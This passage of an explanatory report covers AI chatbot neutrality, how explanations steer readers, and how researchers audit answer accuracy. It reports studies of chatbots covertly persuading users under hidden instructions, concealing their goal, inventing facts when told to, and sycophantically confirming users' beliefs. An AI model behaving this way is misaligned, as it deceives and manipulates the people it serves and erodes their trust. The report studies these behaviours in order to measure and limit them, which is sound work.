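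Developers can train models to cover more views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching more of the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating themselves. One model scored 27 on an automated measure of coverage when prompted for several perspectives, and 47 after training without that prompt. But another model generated the perspectives on the list and people only reviewed them, so a high score may not mean that real groups would feel represented. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains, so some of the views listed in an answer may be the same view in different words.

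### Why complete neutrality is impossible

Political philosophers distinguish several kinds of neutrality. A chatbot could follow a neutral procedure, such as giving each side equal space, or its developer could have a neutral aim and not try to favour anyone. Its answers could also be neutral in effect, leaving each side no stronger or weaker than before. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that the American philosopher John Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably shape which ways of life do well. A chatbot that gives both sides of the gun debate equal space could still move more readers towards one side than the other.

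Some facts and arguments should change people's minds. If a developer trained a model until conversations with it no longer changed how anyone voted, the model would have to hide those facts and arguments, argue against them or even lie, as Stray (2025) explains in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*.

Fisher and colleagues give several further reasons why full neutrality is impossible. Neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are also political positions, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even if a system were neutral, this would be hard to confirm, because nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict all the consequences of an answer. The training data and the people who rate answers also have biases, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average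 could still give a slanted reply.

Under these arguments, some answers can still be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. They judge each by its usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints and respect for the user's control.

| Approximation | What happens | Where it falls short |
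|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | It says something related instead | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | User control |
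| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality has the fewest drawbacks in the table, but a model that follows it could give every user the same slanted answer. Neutrality through diversity depends on models with a range of leanings, but Fisher and colleagues thought that most models at the time leaned liberal. They suggested a "political nutrition label" to show users a model's biases, but left open who should write it.

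They also tested which approximations models used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o gave several views 99% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. The researchers then asked about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives in 69% of its answers. These figures are rough because GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and it agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time. But the test shows how a model's tendency to present several views can extend to questions where its designer doesn't want it.

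### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's rules are in the "Seek the truth together" section of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that models should help users make their own decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda and be objective by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists more specific rules from the February 2025 version. The model should assume an objective point of view and be willing to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and no topic is off limits unless a safety rule applies. The first two are defaults that users can change, for example by asking for a one-sided essay against gun control. That version made an exception for clear moral wrongs such as slavery, which the model should condemn.

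OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that ChatGPT shouldn't simply echo a user's view, and that personal settings may change how it communicates the facts but not the facts themselves. The company also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec* criticised the first version of these rules, from 2024, as a crude form of giving both sides, and called for a clearer separation of facts from values. The later emphasis on objectivity might help with that, but Stray considers the concept too incoherent to be useful. Objectivity gives a model little guidance on weighing gun deaths against gun rights, though it does rule out inventing figures for either side.

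Anthropic published its principles in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should:

- avoid offering political opinions that nobody asked for;
- stay accurate and comprehensive on every topic;
- make the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that their supporters would recognise;
- present several perspectives where there is no consensus on the facts or the morals;
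- prefer neutral words to politically loaded ones;
- engage respectfully with a range of views.

Anthropic puts these instructions in the system prompt of its own app, but businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow them. Anthropic also trains Claude on related character traits, such as answering in a way that would not let anyone identify it as conservative or liberal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) is broader and takes precedence over Anthropic's other guidance for Claude.

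The principles can conflict. Claude should make the best case for a viewpoint on request, but it should also avoid rhetoric that could "unduly" change people's political views. These are compatible only if someone can say what "unduly" means. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize developers' own bias tests, including Anthropic's, for not rigorously defining terms such as "balance". *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* criticizes the constitution for not specifying who may approve changes to it. Users therefore depend on the company to keep the rules even-handed.

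### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't directly regulate the chatbots the public uses. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) quotes the order's two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user's prompt calls for those judgements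 or the user can readily see them.

The rule for developers mainly concerns intent. A developer may have complied even if its model leans to one side because the training data did. A developer who deliberately builds in a lean can apparently comply by disclosing it.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put the principles into their contracting rules and set up a way for staff to report answers that violate them. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the memo doesn't ban any particular model and mainly requires vendors to disclose how they built, trained and modified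 theirs. It exempts national security systems and models under free, open-source licences, among others.

Agencies have started to apply the memo. The Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its contracting staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, was slower. It proposed a contract clause, with comments due by 20 March (Jenner & Block, *AI for GSA Contractors*), and then revised it. The clause was still a draft in August, when the digital rights group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations urged the GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles.

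The order's wording supports that complaint. Its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and people on one side of that dispute are unlikely to call the choice neutral. Fisher and colleagues raise a legal concern about political rules for AI in general, because the US constitution protects companies' speech as well as individuals'. That concern is probably weaker here, since the government is choosing what to buy and companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

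### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed a definition of neutrality called maximum equal approval, under which a chatbot should give the answer that opposing sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. People can test an answer's neutrality by asking both sides what they think of it.

For a prompt *x*, let *Y*(*x*) be the set of all possible responses, and let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be two groups' average approval of a response *y*, from 0 to 1. A response is on the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*), if no other response would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

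*y*\* = arg min over *y* in *P*(*x*) of |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|.

The frontier matters because an answer can have a small gap and still be poor. If a refusal scored 0.2 with both groups, its gap would be zero, but both groups would prefer almost any serious answer.

Along the frontier, one group's approval can rise only if the other's falls. So if the frontier has no breaks, and some responses on it score higher with the first group and others with the second, it has exactly one point where the two scores are equal. A researcher can test only a limited number of responses, and so has to choose the one closest to that point.

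Stray and colleagues justify the standard with research on mediation, where the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides. They also object that a score based on Overton pluralism rises whenever a response adds another view, even if the addition makes the answer harder to read or lowers another group's approval.

### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control, carbon taxes and school vouchers. They used ten prompts per issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each answered every prompt in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer per prompt, bringing the total to 1,600 responses. For the balanced answer, it condensed its two one-sided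 answers into paragraphs of equal length and added a short opening and a closing on the trade-offs.

The 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and read one response about each, without knowing where it came from. They rated each response on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", giving 208,152 ratings in all. On the approval scale, 0 means strong disagreement with that statement, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means strong agreement. In the table, "conservatives" and "liberals" are the people on the more conservative or liberal side of each issue, regardless of how they describe themselves.

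| Response | Conservatives' approval | Liberals' approval | Issues where it was closest to maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
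| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

GPT's default answers scored 0.12 higher among liberals than among conservatives. The balanced version gained 0.08 among conservatives and lost 0.03 among liberals, which reduced the gap to 0.01. Grok's default answers also had a gap of 0.01, but both groups scored the balanced answers 0.08 higher, so Grok's default answers were on the frontier for only one of the 20 issues, compared with 17 for the balanced answers.

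On every issue, at least one kind of response scored above 0.60 with both sides. The default answers leaned different ways on different issues. On school vouchers and hate speech, for example, most models scored higher with conservatives.

Results for individual issues are less certain than these averages. Each kind of response got about 190 readers per issue, split between the two sides, so chance could explain small differences in the gap. The researchers also limited responses to about 150 words and tried the balanced format only with GPT-5.4, so a developer would need to test longer answers and other models separately.

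People like answers that agree with them, so they approve less of balanced ones. Compared with an answer that argued their own side, a balanced answer lowered each group's approval by 0.06 on average, or about 8%. Agreement that the response was fair fell by 2% or less. But approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion, and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services.

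Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced responses, compared with 7% of the defaults and 14% of the one-sided ones. In 45% of the complaints about balanced responses, participants called them one-sided, although both sides had equal space. This fits earlier research on the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

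### Objections to the standard

People can approve of an answer that is false, and the study did little to test how approval relates to truth. The researchers chose issues about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They argue that most real controversies involve values as well as facts. They also expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which should make answers more accurate, but they leave this for future work.

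That expectation seems too optimistic for technical subjects. A lay user who can't spot a wrong figure won't mark an answer down for it, and partisans have little reason to look for errors that help their own side. They also wouldn't catch a mistake that both sides believe. The study's one-sided answers came from a prompt to state arguments "directly as facts", and GPT-5.4 condensed those answers into the balanced ones. It would be safer to check the facts first and use approval only to choose among accurate answers.

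Another objection is that equal treatment favours whoever already has more power. Stray and colleagues answer that seeking equal approval often helps weaker groups, because a minority's approval counts as much as the majority's. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. They accept that weighting the groups unequally might sometimes be better.

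Someone also has to decide which positions an answer should include, and Stray and colleagues suggest basing this on the distribution of opinion. If an answer has room for *k* positions in a population of *n* people, every group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar views should be represented. With room for four positions, a group would need at least a quarter of the population. The rule ignores the quality of arguments, so a widely held but dangerous view would qualify. Stray and colleagues accept this in most cases because they think that suppressing such a view would probably do more harm and that factions shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They would still exclude some content, such as incitement to imminent violence.

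They answer the concern about people who reject any second side by saying that the average loss is small and that people who approve of an answer also tend to say they would use the AI again. But participants rated single answers in a survey. In ordinary use, a person who disliked the balanced answer on abortion could switch to a chatbot that agreed with them. Someone who believes that abortion is killing, or that banning it violates a basic right, may also see presenting two sides as taking a side, and better wording is unlikely to change that.

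## How an explanation steers its reader

An explanation steers its readers when it changes their beliefs or attitudes, whether or not anyone intended it to. Even an accurate answer that gives both sides equal space can do this.

### True sentences that lean

In the vote on fluoride, an explanation can favor either side while stating only accurate facts. "Fluoridation may save each child about a quarter of a decayed tooth" and "About one person in eight has marks on their teeth that bother them" are both fair reports of Cochrane's estimates, but a resident who reads only one of them learns about either the benefit or the harm. Refusing to answer can have the same effect. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The models declined to describe the bad effects of Biden's policies 36% of the time, compared with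 17% for Trump's.

The order of facts can slant an answer even when it omits nothing. "Fluoridation reaches every child who drinks tap water, but residents can't easily opt out" states the same facts as "Residents can't easily opt out of fluoridation, but it reaches every child who drinks tap water." Whatever follows the "but" tends to sound like the conclusion. In a longer answer, the opening probably matters more.

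Emphasis can change how readers react to a number. "12% of people have marks that bother them" sounds worse than "88% of people have no marks that bother them." The space given to a fact also matters, as in the nuclear answer that gave the death rates a single line.

The name an explanation uses for a substance can bring associations. A chatbot explaining water fluoridation can say that towns add "a mineral that occurs naturally in water" or that many of them add "fluorosilicic acid, a by-product of fertiliser manufacture". Both descriptions are accurate, but neither gives the dose.

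An answer can also favor one side through its choice of sources. "The American Dental Association supports fluoridation" and "A federal review linked higher fluoride exposure to lower IQ in children" each rely on a respectable body, and a lay user cannot easily tell which others the chatbot could have cited.

Tone is harder to assess. A chatbot could report the lack of data on whether fluoride at 0.7 mg/L affects IQ as "Reviewers have not shown that this level affects IQ" or as "Reviewers cannot rule out that this level affects IQ." The first sounds reassuring and the second alarming, though the evidence is the same.

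The closing recommendation can also steer the reader. "If you're worried, your dentist can explain the benefits" and "If you're worried, a reverse-osmosis filter removes most of the fluoride" both look like practical help, but the first implies that the worry is unfounded and the second that it is justified.

In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) points out that an answer could present a new regulation as a safeguard (consumer protection, accountability, stability) or as a burden (compliance costs, paperwork, lost flexibility) without saying anything false. Camargo also proves that someone who sees only a system's answers can't tell whether a slant comes from the model or from something the operator added afterwards. An auditor who finds a slant may therefore need access to the whole system to find its cause.

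### Summaries at the top of the page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms.

Readers of the benefit version had attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable than people who saw no summary, and readers of the harm version had attitudes 0.27 standard deviations less favourable. Two similar people who ran the same search could therefore end up about half a standard deviation apart, depending on which summary they saw.

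The summaries had a weaker effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Only the harm summaries clearly shifted these, by 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations. However, the difference between the harm and benefit summaries was not statistically significant, so these results don't show that harms persuade more than benefits.

Moving a harm summary from the middle of the page to the top added 0.17 standard deviations to its effect on attitudes. Moving a benefit summary the same way added about 0.10, which could be due to chance. Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. Many of the lay users who rely on such summaries fit this description. The study measured attitudes in the same session, so it does not show how long the changes last.

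Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, examined the effect of order more closely in a shopping task. They asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products, including a camera and garbage bags. Participants gave one rating after reading the product description, a second after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and a third after reading the other. To create a positive and a negative summary of each product, the researchers reversed the verdicts in real summaries but kept the structure.

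Whatever participants read first anchored their judgement. Reviews could still shift that judgement when read second, but AI summaries read second had much less influence. Negative summaries moved people more than positive ones. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes affected their judgement more. Wang and colleagues conclude that readers often underestimate the influence of AI summaries.

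That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, since someone could find a summary unhelpful and still know that it had swayed them. People may also hold firmer views on fluoride than on garbage bags. Still, the finding about order suggests an experiment that search companies could easily run. They could show a few extracts from the sources above the summary and see whether readers' judgements change.

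### How summaries change the slant of their source

A summary can also have a different slant from its source. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. Between 22% and 26% of the interview summaries had a different label from their source. For reviews, the figure was about 15% for three of the models and 35% for the fourth.

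Most of the changes were mild. Summaries tended to shift interviews from negative to neutral or from neutral to negative, and reviews from positive to neutral. Complete reversals were rare. Only about 2% of review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one.

The published version of the paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), tested more models and put the average share of changed labels at 26%. It also reported that 10% of summaries favoured the beginning of the source, meaning their wording was noticeably closer to the first third of the source than to the middle third. Reviewers often state their main point early, so some of these may have been good summaries.

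UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people chose to buy a product 84% of the time after reading a model's summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the original. This result is best known as a 32% increase in the likelihood of buying, but the rise is 32 percentage points, which makes buying about 62% more likely. The test had only 70 participants, and the researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. It shows that a summary that reverses a review can change decisions, but gives little evidence about the effect of an ordinary summary.

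The researchers also tried 18 remedies. One was to summarise the beginning, middle and end of a text separately, with about the same number of words for each. Some remedies helped particular models with particular problems, but none worked in every case and a few made other faults worse.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Most chatbots are not instructed to persuade anyone, but they can still shift opinions. Potter and colleagues showed this early on, during the 2024 US presidential campaign, when Biden was still the expected Democratic nominee. They had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with one of three models for five exchanges, while 240 others wrote their own thoughts. The models' instructions did not mention persuasion. Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after.

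Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points among those who talked to a model. Compared with the people who only wrote, the gain was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise in Biden's lead from 0.7% to 4.6%, because it counts everyone above 50 points as a full vote for Biden. An undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 was therefore counted as a Biden voter.

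The most slanted of the three models moved undecided voters furthest but had the least effect on Trump supporters, some of whom complained about its bias and became more committed to Trump. The least slanted model moved Trump supporters about four times as far. These groups were small, so the comparison is uncertain, but it suggests that an answer can influence sceptical readers more when it seems fair to them.

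Potter and colleagues could not say what caused the shift. The models' slant may have swayed voters, or voters may have learned accurate information about the policies.

Later work found similar effects. In Aldahoul and Ibrahim's *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position. People who followed the news or knew language models well moved about as much as everyone else. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), models deliberately given a partisan bias influenced even people from the opposing party. People with prior knowledge of AI were influenced slightly less, but the relationship was weak.

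### Why facts persuade

Experiments on deliberate persuasion help show which parts of an answer change people's minds. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. The models followed one of eight instructions, most drawn from research on persuasion.

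The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Personalising the argument added less than half a point on average. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

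More claims also meant more errors. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and an automated fact-checker rated 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were rated accurate. That is roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation when it was instructed to use facts, compared with about two otherwise.

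The errors themselves don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

Accurate facts can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and had a model argue against it. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows the average fall in belief on a 100-point scale, among 1,290 people whose belief started at about 82.

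| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Model instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model instructed to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. It lacked facts, sources and logical argument, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The study could also have missed differences of up to about half the standard effect. In a second experiment, a single tailored message was roughly 80% as effective as a full conversation, so a single tailored answer may be enough to change someone's mind.

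The brief version's result seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding. The brief version contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, so at 0.3 points per claim it should have been about 2.5 points less effective, but if anything it did better. The two studies counted claims differently and covered different subjects. For conspiracy theories, at least, choosing the right evidence may matter more than supplying a lot of it.

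### Eight weeks of ordinary use

These experiments required participants to discuss a set subject, but chatbot users normally choose their own. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that requirement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

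The covert version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), which would take a person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the 50th percentile to the 64th.

Basic income rarely came up, which explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the hidden-instruction group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings.

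But the rarity of the covert arguments can't fully explain their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive them, and it was still only 0.068. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their opinions shifted no more. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the overt condition. A remark about basic income at the end of a reply about household budgets is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation about basic income.

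Timing probably also matters. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some of their participants after a month, they found about 40% of the original effect remained.

These results are more reassuring about a company slipping a cause into unrelated chats than about explanations, because someone who asks whether the town should add fluoride has already raised the subject and wants a full answer. In a smaller test closer to this situation, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had instructions either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced account of its pros and cons. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.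 Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 standard deviations. A slanted answer to a direct question might have an effect of about this size, though payment may have made people more attentive than usual.

Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues argue that this commercial cost limits covert persuasion. The cost would do less to limit a slant that most users like.

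### When changing a mind is teaching

Stray argued that some facts should change people's minds. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot told to inform people shifted their views about as much as one told to persuade them. The size of the shift therefore can't show whether a chatbot has taught its user or steered them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the land is poor scrub when endangered species live there. It might instead get the facts right but pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, against their own values. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. The same things can happen in reverse to someone who would have supported the project.

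Changing a person's mind is legitimate teaching when accurate evidence, given in proportion, produces the change and the person still makes the value judgement. It is steering when the change depends on the framing, so that an equally accurate answer that changed the order or the names, or included the omitted facts, would have led the person to a different conclusion. If a parent stops believing that vaccines cause autism after reading about the large studies, no fair rewording of the evidence would reverse the change. A resident who opposes fluoridation because of the words "fertiliser by-product" might well change their mind after reading about the dose.

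A developer can test how much an explanation steers its readers by writing two accurate answers to the same question that lean in opposite directions, showing them and the system's own answer to separate groups of readers, and comparing the groups' views. If the two slanted answers lead to very different views, framing matters a lot for that subject. If readers of the system's answer end up close to one of those groups, the developer should review that answer. It may still be right, because the evidence may favour that side.

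The test can show that framing influences readers, but not which framing is fairest. For example, it can't show whether an answer about nuclear power should start with coal.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, follow earlier work in holding that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden. A user who asks for the best case for fluoridation knows that the answer will be one-sided, but someone who gets the same text in reply to a neutral question does not know this, even if every fact in it is correct.

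### Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether a notice to that effect reduces persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and was instructed to use facts and hide its goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice differed.

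| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Learning the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its effect. It also made people argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative.

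This seems to conflict with Costello and colleagues, who found no clear loss when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, but their estimate was imprecise and does not quite rule out a loss of about half. Their participants also learned only that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's learned that a campaign's chatbot had instructions to conceal its goal, which is a good reason for distrust. The evidence against a conspiracy theory may also be strong enough to persuade people who are somewhat suspicious of the AI.

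Disclosure therefore helps, but a shift of 6.3 points is still substantial. The notice might lose its effect once people have seen it many times, and it works only if the company is honest. It is also of limited use against unintended slant, because a developer can't disclose a purpose it doesn't have. An ordinary explainer may help users more by telling them what the answer leaves out, for example, "This compares nuclear power only with coal."

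### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To avoid having people read the conversations, they used Claude models to rate each one's potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. They checked the models' ratings against human labels on a separate set of conversations.

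Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. But if there were 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

Rates were much higher in some subjects when the researchers included moderate cases, such as a model giving biased information or failing to challenge a misperception. About 5% of conversations in each of two subjects, health and society and culture, had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development. Many lay users' questions about science and policy would fall into the two higher-risk subjects.

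Distorted beliefs most often came from the model sycophantically confirming what the user already thought. The next most common cause was false precision about things nobody could know, while invented facts were fairly rare. On value judgements, users usually asked the model for a verdict and accepted the one it gave, and few pushed back.

These figures mostly describe the potential for distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. They could detect such cases only if the user revealed them in the same conversation, and a user who was unaware of being misled would have no reason to do so.

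In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trains a model on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave higher scores to the answers with more potential to distort.

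## Checking the accuracy of explanations

User ratings are a poor guide to accuracy, so people who know the subject have to check a system's explanations against evidence. The results depend heavily on how they check, and audits from 2025 and 2026 report failure rates from 7% to 90%.

### The procedure

1. Collect questions in the words lay users type. A parent asks "is fluoride bad for kids", not "What is the association between fluoride exposure and cognition?" Include vague questions and ones that assume something false.
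2. Write the criteria before seeing any answers, with examples of what counts as a serious error.
3. Split each answer into single claims.
4. Check each claim against a good source. Record whether the source supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
5. List the points a good answer needs, and score omissions separately from errors.
6. Have at least two people rate the same answers independently, without knowing which system wrote them, and report how often they agree.
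7. Ask each question several times, in new conversations.
8. If an AI grader does most of the scoring, have experts score a sample and publish the comparison.

Language models now do much of the splitting and checking. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of Google's AI search summaries in March and April 2026 and had Grok 4.1 split them into 98,020 claims. Each claim had to state one fact, make sense on its own and be about the world rather than a source. Two people then checked the 1,379 claims from 100 summaries and found that only 24 broke a rule, but that Grok had missed 273 facts. An auditor who checks only the listed claims could easily overlook such omissions.

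Grok then compared each claim with the pages that the summary cited.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support in a cited page | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflict between cited pages | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Contradiction by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing on the point in any cited page | 7.0% |

The study's main figure, that 11% of claims were unsupported, combines the last three labels. One claim labeled "incorrect" was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the cited pages described the mission looping around it without entering orbit.

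This method tests whether the citations support the answer, not whether the answer is true. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, measured both in Google's summaries for health questions and found almost no correlation between them (0.01). To measure accuracy, an auditor needs sources chosen independently of the answer, such as recent systematic reviews.

### One answer, two scores

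Suppose a resident asks about fluoride and gets a long answer with 20 claims, of which the evidence supports 17. The answer's precision, the share of its claims that are supported, is 17/20 = 0.85. Before the test, experts listed 25 points that a full answer needs, and this one covers 15. Its recall, the share of needed points it covers, is 15/25 = 0.60. Researchers often combine the two with the harmonic mean, known as the F1 score:

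F1 = 2 × (0.85 × 0.60) / (0.85 + 0.60) ≈ 0.70

An answer with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.85 would also score 0.70. If it had 20 claims, eight would be unsupported instead of three, and a lay user couldn't tell which eight. Most people would probably be better off with the first answer, unless it left out something like the dose.

The score also treats all errors alike. It would be the same whether the three unsupported claims were all wrong publication dates or one of them was that water with 0.7 mg/L of fluoride has been proven to lower IQ. A system can raise its score by padding its explanation. Adding 20 obviously true sentences about water and teeth would raise precision to 37/40, or about 0.93, and F1 to 0.73, without correcting any errors.

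It is therefore better to report precision and recall separately, with a list of the serious errors. The test also needs many answers, because even if the 20 claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 20 would run from about 0.64 to 0.95.

### How far the raters agree

Two raters can agree often by luck. If each marked 95% of claims as supported, choosing at random, they would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, then

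κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

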